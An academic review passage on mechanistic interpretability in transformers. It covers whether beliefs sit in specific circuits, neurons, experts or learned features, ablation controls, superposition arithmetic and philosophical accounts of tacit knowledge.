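There is evidence that different circuits in GPT-2 can perform the same task. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) designed a search that penalises overlap with circuits it has already found. It produced two circuits of more than 1,100 connections that each performed the two-name task perfectly. They shared only 96 connections, about 4 per cent of their combined total. Those 96 do not seem to be an essential core, because Chen and colleagues also found a working circuit of just three connections, and could still find good circuits after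 excluding any one of the three.

Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms coexist in normal operation. The objection to optimised edits also applies here. These circuits were found by optimisation and tested with about 96 per cent of the model's connections set to zero, so the search may have assembled circuits that can do the task alone but that the intact model does not rely on.

Yavuz's experiments on two-step questions are less open to this objection, because they use activations from ordinary runs. To reach the answer "Scar" to one question, the model must first work out that the main character of *The Lion King* is Simba. Yavuz asked a model only for the main character, then copied the activations of 12 neurons into its run on the full question. Across three small models and a range of questions, this made the model favour the intermediate answer, such as "Simba", in 28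 of 32 cases. In 17 of those 28, two non-overlapping groups of neurons were each sufficient. Activations from unrelated questions also weakened the right answer considerably, so part of the effect is disruption rather than the transfer of "Simba".

One reply is that different circuits need not mean different mechanisms. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied how five Pythia models copy a token that appeared earlier in the prompt. They extracted 75 circuits, varying only how common the tokens were. The circuits had different connections, but those found with common tokens also worked on rare ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core that most conditions shared recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers that used separate components for two rules, and their tests detected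 the difference.

Mahale found the opposite for the two-name task, where one circuit's behavior was almost unrelated to another's. Makou and colleagues kept their settings the same and varied only the tokens, which may explain the difference. When two studies differ on where a belief is held, a sensible check would be to test each circuit on the other study's prompts.

Williams and colleagues question whether a network must have one true decomposition. Biologists study organs, cells or molecules depending on what they want to explain, without deciding which level is the real one. Treating networks the same way removes the conflict between explanations at different levels. It helps less with the XOR network, because Méloux and colleagues deliberately compared explanations with the same purpose and level of detail.

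How much it matters whether a location is unique depends on the experimenter's purpose. Someone who only wants to make a model say "Rome" can edit any location that works. But someone who wants to remove or monitor the belief that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris has to find every location that can produce the answer "Paris".

### Models with known mechanisms

If researchers build a model around a mechanism, they can check whether an interpretability method finds it. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) describes several benchmarks of this kind. Tracr turns short programs into transformers, and InterpBench provides more realistic transformers with known circuits. Both test whether a method finds the right components. The paper adds a benchmark for explaining what those components do.

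Knowing the program a model implements does not always determine which circuit is correct. In one Tracr model, a connection carries only token positions, which are the same for every input. Miller and colleagues found that this connection belongs to the correct circuit under zero ablation but not under resample ablation. Chen and colleagues object more generally that these benchmarks assume a single correct mechanism.

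Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested faithfulness scores in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, using InterpBench and four tasks in pretrained models. They compared pairs of circuits of the same size and checked whether the circuit that better reproduced the model's answers to new prompts also ranked higher on faithfulness. On the pretrained models, with resampled activations, the worse circuit ranked higher in 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of pairs, depending on how they had found the circuits. On one InterpBench task, they compared the known circuit with altered versions of it. Under zero ablation, the worse circuit ranked higher in 71.7 per cent of these comparisons, and in those cases it matched the model's answers 61 percentage points less often, on average, than the better one.

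Geng and colleagues attribute such errors to changes in the inputs to a circuit's components. Ablating everything outside the circuit changes these inputs, which disrupts some circuits more than others. In 100 selected cases where the score had ranked the worse circuit higher, they restored some of the original signals, and the score then ranked the better circuit higher in 96 of them. But their standard for a better circuit also relies on an ablation, so for the pretrained models the errors may partly be disagreements between two imperfect measures.

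### Controls for a claim about location

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends four tests for a proposed set of components: remove it, keep it and replace everything else, swap its activations between inputs, and check its effect on other behaviours. The first two tests also compare the set with random sets of the same size. Researchers who say where a model holds a belief or preference need a few more controls, each of which rules out a different error.

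| Control | Error it excludes |
|---|---|
| Intervene on random components, and optimise those edits equally well | The chosen location looked special only because it received a better edit |
| Add other vectors of the same length | Any push of that size would have had the same effect |
| Measure answers and choices that should not change | The intervention damaged the model or changed its behaviour generally |
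| Use zero, mean and resampled values | The effect came from an abnormal value or the loss of a constant signal |
| Remove the state as well as insert it | The location can control the behaviour but normally plays no part in it |
| Test new wordings, subjects and personas | The intervention works only in contexts like those used to find it |
| Try to predict the same results from the text with a separate model | The probe detected the wording or topic and not the model's own state |

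A steering vector can look more specific than it is when it is compared only with random vectors. In the past-tense experiment in Qwen, a random vector had an effect of 17.5 per cent, compared with 54 per cent for the function vector. But three other vectors of the same length, including one for a different task, had effects of 61 to 67 per cent. Vectors built for other purposes are therefore a stricter comparison. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports that random vectors made some larger Qwen models drift towards English, so an experimenter has to measure their effect instead of assuming that it is zero.

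Self-repair and redundancy can let other components make up for a removed one, so the removal test should also cover that component's likely substitutes. To identify off-target effects, the experimenter has to decide in advance which answers should change.

A text baseline is easy to overlook because it involves no intervention. Without one, Gilg and colleagues could have attributed the whole effect of Gemma's evil persona to the model's internal state.

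## How far transformers divide into separate parts

The claim that one component holds one belief assumes that a model divides into parts with different jobs. This could mean three things:

- The model has separate physical parts: different neurons, attention heads or weights do different jobs.
- It has separate functions: an experimenter can disrupt one ability and spare another, even if the same neurons contribute to both.
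- It has separately changeable contents: it can gain or lose one piece of information and keep the rest.

A network can have some of these properties without the others. Plaut's reading network had two physically separate routes, but neither was reserved for concrete words or for abstract ones. The value slot that Steele, Wen and Han found is used to answer questions about both belief and reality, yet an experimenter can change a single answer by changing the slot's contents.

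Different interventions need different kinds of separation. Ablating an attention head to find out what it does requires separate physical parts, because the ablation removes everything the head contributes. Projecting out a direction, or steering along it, requires only that the direction serve one function. A weight edit meant to change one belief requires that the belief can change without changing the model's other contents, wherever the model stores them. Activation patching needs less separation. If two prompts differ only in the landmark they mention, a component with several functions carries mostly similar information in both runs, so replacing its activation mainly changes the information about the landmark.

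### Why neurons and heads do several jobs

Training does not require each neuron in a network to have a single role. In principle, one could rotate a model's residual stream, adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, and get the same outputs, so its individual coordinates need not mean anything. In MLP layers, however, the non-linear function acts on each neuron separately, which can make it useful for a neuron to have a specific role.

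The choice of non-linear function can greatly affect how many neurons specialise in one task. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, trained small recurrent networks, which process an input step by step, on 11 tasks. They then tried to separate two of the tasks, responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger. In networks using the softplus function, 74 per cent of the neurons were specialised for one of the two tasks, compared with 30 per cent in networks using tanh.

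Saha and colleagues scored each ablation by how much it harmed the task it targeted and spared the other. Ablating specialised neurons scored 0.59 in the softplus networks but 0.00 in the tanh networks, because it damaged the other task too much. They then looked for a rotation that separated the tasks, and removed subspaces instead of neurons. This raised the tanh score to 0.37, and to 0.47 when the subspaces did not have to be perpendicular. The tanh networks therefore kept the two tasks partly separate, but not in separate neurons.

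Saha and colleagues also separated grammar and meaning into different subspaces in language models, but they tested the separation by checking which sentences lay close together in each subspace, not by ablation. Like a successful probe, this shows that the information can be separated, but not that the model uses it separately.

An attention head that copies information from one position to another can serve several tasks, because copying is useful whenever a model has to look something up. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, extracted circuits for ten main tasks from five models with two to eight billion parameters. The circuits for three tasks that involve keeping track of people or objects shared an average of 27 per cent of their combined connections, compared with a median of 11 per cent for all pairs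 of tasks. Every circuit also included every MLP layer, so removing a whole MLP layer would disturb all the tasks.

### Superposition

A rotation cannot fully separate features in superposition, because they outnumber the dimensions. The simplest case has three features in a plane, with directions of length one that lie 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−½, √3/2), d₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

The readout of a feature is the dot product of the activation with the feature's direction. When only the second feature is present, the activation is d₂ and the feature's readout is 1. Projecting out d₁ leaves (0, √3/2), which lowers that readout to (√3/2)² = 0.75. By symmetry, the third feature's readout also falls from 1 to 0.75 when only that feature is present. An ablation meant to remove only the first feature therefore also weakens each of the other two by a quarter.

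The damage is much worse when two features occur together. If the second and third are both present, the activation is d₂ + d₃ = (−1, 0), and each has a readout of ½. This activation lies entirely along the first direction, so projecting out d₁ leaves (0, 0). Both features are erased, although the first feature, which the experimenter was trying to remove, was absent.

In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Nelson Elhage and colleagues studied small networks that had to compress many features into a few dimensions. When each feature was rarely present, the networks stored extra features in overlapping directions, sometimes in regular arrangements such as a triangle. Rarity helps because two features then seldom occur together and interfere with each other. This overlap, called superposition, also helps explain why single neurons respond to unrelated things, because if there are more features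 than neurons, each feature cannot have its own neuron.

In a real model the overlaps are usually much smaller. Projecting out one direction lowers the readout of another feature to:

remaining readout = 1 − overlap²

Here the overlap is the dot product of the removed direction and the feature's direction. Removing one direction with an overlap of 0.1 reduces the feature's readout by only 1 per cent, but removing 50 mutually perpendicular directions that each have this overlap halves it. This is a problem for experiments that remove a whole family of directions, such as all those that seem to encode a preference.

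Superposition alone does not settle whether a network has separate functions, because a computation may still work well after all its features have lost 1 per cent of their strength. Saha and colleagues point out that superposition describes how features share dimensions, whereas whether functions are separate depends on what an ablation disrupts and what it spares.

### Weights that serve one task

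Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, looked for separate parts among a network's weights. They took a trained network and, without changing its weights, learned a mask, which is a list of which weights to keep and which to delete. The mask's training favours keeping few weights while the network still performs one chosen task. Reversing the mask then deletes the weights used for that task and keeps the others.

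A simple feedforward network and a recurrent network each had to compute two sums, a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each sum. After researchers deleted the weights used for a + b, the feedforward network got 20 per cent of the a + b sums right and 94 per cent of the c + d sums. The recurrent network got 2 per cent and 100 per cent. Deleting the weights used for c + d had the opposite effect.

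This is a very clean double dissociation, but both tasks are addition. The networks had learned the same operation twice, in different weights. A separation between two abilities is therefore not evidence that they are different kinds of ability. Similarly, if removing one set of weights stopped a model from naming the Eiffel Tower's city in English and removing another stopped it from doing so in French, the model might have stored one fact twice.

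Csordás and colleagues conclude that weight sharing between two tasks depends more on shared inputs and outputs than on how similar the tasks are. In another experiment, they used networks that translate commands such as "jump twice" into moves, and trained a mask on examples that included "jump" alone but not combined with other words. In a recurrent network, this mask deleted almost half of the output weights for the "jump" move, and the masked network did badly on the missing combinations. The network seems to have learned partly separate patterns for different combinations instead of one rule for all of them. A small transformer behaved similarly.

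### Looking for a language network

The human brain has regions that respond strongly to language and much less to arithmetic or music. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) used a method from brain imaging to look for a counterpart in language models. They gave each model 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words, and recorded every coordinate of the residual stream after each layer. They defined the model's language units as the one per cent of coordinates that most reliably responded more to the sentences than to the made-up words.

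Mistral-7B normally continues "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog", but when its language units were set to zero, it wrote "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". Removing the same number of random units left the sentence intact. In ten models, removing even the top 0.125 per cent of units caused a large drop on tests of grammar and language understanding.

The loss extended beyond language, however. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without its language units cannot understand its input, and so cannot do any task presented in words. By contrast, people with damage to the brain's language regions can often still do arithmetic. The ablation shows that some units matter more than others, but not that language is separate from the model's other abilities.

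Hanna and colleagues suspect that AlKhamissi and colleagues' method finds outliers instead of language units. Some coordinates have values up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer, and even rounding them can ruin a model. This is a serious objection to setting the units to zero, but a weaker one to how they were chosen, because the selection statistic accounts for each unit's variability, so a large value is not enough for selection. Ablating known outliers separately would help settle the question.

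The same method did badly with other abilities. AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for units for mathematics and for theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe, but their results varied from model to model. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, then tested 16 models with up to 90 billion parameters. They identified theory-of-mind units by comparing responses to stories about false beliefs with responses to stories about outdated photographs. Removing these units harmed theory of mind no more than removing random units did, and less than removing the units for mathematics did. Evidently, a unit can respond strongly to stories about beliefs without being needed to answer questions about them.

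### Neurons for kinds of reasoning

Choosing neurons by their effects instead of their responses gives a much clearer separation. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* covers 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. For each task, the researchers wrote pairs of problems that differ in one detail and have different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They estimated each MLP neuron's importance like this:

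importance = difference in the neuron's activation between the two problems × sensitivity of the answer to that activation

They then took the 0.1 per cent of neurons most important for one task, replaced their activations with those from the altered problems, and tested the model on the other tasks.

| Neurons replaced | Accuracy lost on other tasks in the same domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
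|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | Under 0.5% |
| Mathematics, logic and code | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Setting the neurons to zero or to their average produced similar selective losses. GPT-2, which cannot do the reasoning tasks, had only a broad division between language and everything else. The finer divisions therefore probably reflect how the larger models solve the problems and not just the vocabulary of the prompts.

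The result is evidence that broad kinds of thinking use separate physical parts of the model, but not that narrower abilities do. Disabling neurons chosen for one task also impaired other tasks in the same domain, so those tasks shared parts. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) similarly reports that different kinds of grammatical agreement share units. Removing the one per cent of units most relevant to a grammatical pattern lowered accuracy by 7.6 per cent, against 1.7 per cent for random units. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) reports that lesions modelled on aphasia, a loss of language after brain injury, can isolate circuits for particular language functions, although the resulting deficits are highly entangled.

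Hanna and colleagues found less separation in their smaller models. Circuits for two tasks about the form of language, such as making a verb agree with its subject, shared a median of 15 per cent of their combined connections. Circuits for a form task and a task such as recalling a capital shared 11 per cent. The division was clearer when they used a circuit from one task to perform another. Form circuits recovered a median of 11 per cent of the model's performance on other form tasks, but only 1 per cent on the remaining tasks. The other circuits recovered 14 per cent on each other's tasks and 5 per cent on form tasks. Circuits can evidently be somewhat interchangeable without having many parts in common.

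### Experts and subjects

Mixture-of-experts models seem the most likely transformers to have separate parts, because each token passes through only a few of the many small networks, called experts, in each layer. In *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026) tested Command A+, a 218-billion-parameter model that uses eight of 128 ordinary experts for each token. They chose in advance the 16 experts most associated with each of six areas (Arabic, Chinese, Spanish, mathematics, code and general knowledge), then switched off one group at a time.

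A family of experts counted as a module if removing it harmed performance in its own area more than removing 16 random experts did, and at least three times as much as it harmed performance in any other area compared. Only the Arabic family clearly passed. Removing it raised the model's perplexity on Arabic text by a factor of about 6, from 8.2 to 49, and on English text by a factor of about 1.5.

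Whether the other families looked selective depended on the measurement. The Spanish family looked selective on one collection of texts, but on Wikipedia articles, removing it also harmed Arabic enough to make the family a borderline case. The mathematics family looked selective when measured by the probability the model gave to the right answers, but removing it lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on mathematics problems and 11 points on a test of general reasoning. Removing the code experts made code much less predictable to the model but did not change its score on 60 programming problems. The accuracy figures are rough because some of these tests were small, with only 25 mathematics problems. Three of the six families would have passed under a more lenient rule.

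Salomone and colleagues suggest that Arabic separates easily because it has its own script and vocabulary, while mathematics, code and general reasoning share components. *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026) reports a similar contrast in three models. A probe could identify a text's subject from a model's activations more than 85 per cent of the time, but the subjects had no dedicated weights. Each language did have its own set of weights, and these sets hardly overlapped.

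Designers can also build more separation into a model. *EMO* (2026) describes a model whose training makes all the tokens in a document share a pool of experts. Its experts came to specialise by subject, and small groups of them still worked without the others. Results about one model's parts may therefore not hold for a model trained differently.

Even the clearest of these separations is much coarser than a single belief. A model could have separate parts for Arabic, arithmetic and social reasoning and still use exactly the same parts for information about the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. Information about the two landmarks concerns the same subject, can come up in the same language, and calls for the same kind of reasoning.

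### Directions and learned features as the units

Beliefs might correspond to directions rather than to neurons or experts. Two results support this. In the tanh networks, removing subspaces separated tasks that removing neurons could not separate. In GPT-2 small, information about position in the two-name task was spread over many heads but lay along one direction in the residual stream.

To find such directions without deciding beforehand what to look for, researchers train sparse autoencoders. These learn a dictionary of directions and describe each activation as a sum of a few of them:

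activation ≈ fixed vector + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

Each a is zero or positive, and training keeps most of them at zero for any one input. The dictionary usually has more directions, n, than there are dimensions, so it can in principle separate features in superposition. The Golden Gate Bridge direction in Claude 3 Sonnet came from a dictionary like this, so at least some learned features have effects that match their labels.

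Williams and colleagues warn that "feature" can mean either a direction inside the model or the thing in the world that direction stands for, such as the bridge. The distinction matters because a model could use one direction for several contents in different contexts, as with the value slot, or several directions for one content.

Another limit of learned features as units is feature splitting, which Bricken and colleagues reported in 2023. A single feature in a small dictionary often splits into several in a larger one. For example, a small dictionary might have one feature for landmarks in Paris, and a larger one might have separate features for the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre. Ablating the small dictionary's feature would disturb answers about both buildings. The researcher's choice of dictionary size would therefore partly determine whether the model seems to store them separately.

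A dictionary can also combine features that the network represents separately. In the triangle, the activation is (−1, 0) when the second and third features are both present. A dictionary with only the three original directions needs two features to describe this activation, but adding (−1, 0) as a fourth direction reduces that to one. Since training favours descriptions with few active features, it may add the combined direction if the two features often occur together. Deleting the combined feature would then remove both original features.

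Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one true decomposition, so feature splitting matters less to them. Their view seems right for counting beliefs, since it is also vague how many beliefs a person has. For example, it is not obvious whether someone who believes that the tower is in Paris has a second belief that it is in France. But a dictionary would still be faulty if removing its features had the wrong effects.

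Reconstruction error is harder to dismiss. If a dictionary accounts for 90 per cent of an activation's squared length, the part it misses has the other 10 per cent and is therefore about 32 per cent as long as the activation (√0.1 ≈ 0.32). Gilg and colleagues changed nearly all of Gemma's choices with pushes of only 6 per cent of the average activation length. An error of this size could therefore contain whatever decides a choice, and deleting every preference feature in the dictionary would leave it in place.

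A list of active features also doesn't show how the model combines them, and a belief depends on that combination. "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "The Eiffel Tower is not in Paris" would presumably both activate features for the tower and the city. Removing the Paris feature would stop the model from using the concept of Paris in any context, which is a much larger change than removing one belief about the tower.

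### What a lack of separate parts implies for beliefs

Ramsey, Stich and Garon thought that a network without discrete representations has no distinct beliefs. Evidence that transformers share neurons between tasks is not enough to show that they lack distinct beliefs, because the tasks may still use separate directions in activation space.

They would accept a hidden encoding of separate items as counter-evidence. The best evidence of such an encoding would be a general method for changing one item together with its consequences, along with an experiment in which one stored item contributed to an inference while another, equally relevant, did not. Weight editing has not produced such a method, and most work relevant to the experiment concerns information in the prompt, not in the weights.

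If Egan is right that beliefs need not correspond to parts, a lack of separate parts refutes only claims about where a model holds its beliefs. On this view, training on synthetic documents comes closest to changing a single belief, even though researchers don't choose where in the model the change happens.

This view would be hard to defend if no method could change one content without changing others, for example if every method that made a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome also changed where it placed unrelated landmarks. There is some evidence of this kind, since training on invented documents made one model far more inclined to rate Harry Potter as real. But defenders can always blame the method and hope for a better one. To keep the view testable, they should say in advance how much change in unrelated answers would be too much.

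Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, asks for less than a belief and more than correct answers. Her account develops Martin Davies's 1990 definition of tacit knowledge, in which a system knows a rule tacitly if the rule describes a structure that guides its behaviour, even though nobody could read the rule off the system directly. Davies set three conditions:

- Semantic description: the system's inputs and outputs mean something.
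- Causal systematicity: outputs that follow from the same fact have a common cause inside the system.
- Syntactic structure: inputs with related meanings share some property that leads the system to process them in the same way.

Causal systematicity is the most important condition for interventions. Two networks could both answer "Paris" to every question about the Eiffel Tower's location, one by using a single internal state for all the questions and the other by memorising each answer separately. They behave identically, but changing that state in the first network changes all its answers about the tower, while each change in the second affects only one question. Answers about the Brandenburg Gate should not change in either network.

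Davies doubted that distributed networks could meet the condition about shared properties, because their patterns for coffee vary. Budding replies that the condition only requires similar inputs to lie close together in a transformer's vector space. The reply is even simpler for repeated words, because before the first layer a transformer looks up the same vector for a token each time it occurs, apart from any information about its position. The difficult cases are different words for the same thing, such as "cheese" and *fromage*.

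Budding regards the Eiffel Tower edit as preliminary evidence of a common cause, because changing the answer to one prompt also changed the answers to paraphrases and left most other facts alone. She adds that the results were imperfect, that superposition may blur the boundaries between causes, and that a common cause may span several layers. She would count it as evidence against tacit knowledge if changing the answer to one wording didn't change the answers to related wordings, or if it changed unrelated answers.

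Later results count against her on some of these points. Edits often fail when the question reverses the relation or uses a synonym. The paraphrase results are also less informative than they look, because the paraphrases usually repeat the name on which the edit depends. The editor that Hase and colleagues trained in 2021 made models' answers much more consistent across wordings, so an edit may create a common cause of those answers that was not there before.

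A better test would ablate a candidate state in an unedited model and check whether all the answers that depend on the fact fail together, including answers to reversed questions and to questions in other languages. The circuits that Hanna and colleagues extracted suggest that the result would be mixed. The circuit for naming a country's capital and the one for naming a capital's country shared 43 per cent of their combined connections, which is far more than most pairs of tasks shared but well short of a single mechanism. The networks that learned addition twice show that a model can also behave systematically without a common cause.

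Passing the test would not settle whether the model has a belief. Budding notes that philosophers have denied that tacit knowledge is belief, partly because tacit knowledge is used only in particular circumstances, such as forming sentences, while a person can use a belief in many kinds of reasoning and action. If a model used a single state for every answer about where the tower is, it would meet her condition even if it never used that state to plan a journey.
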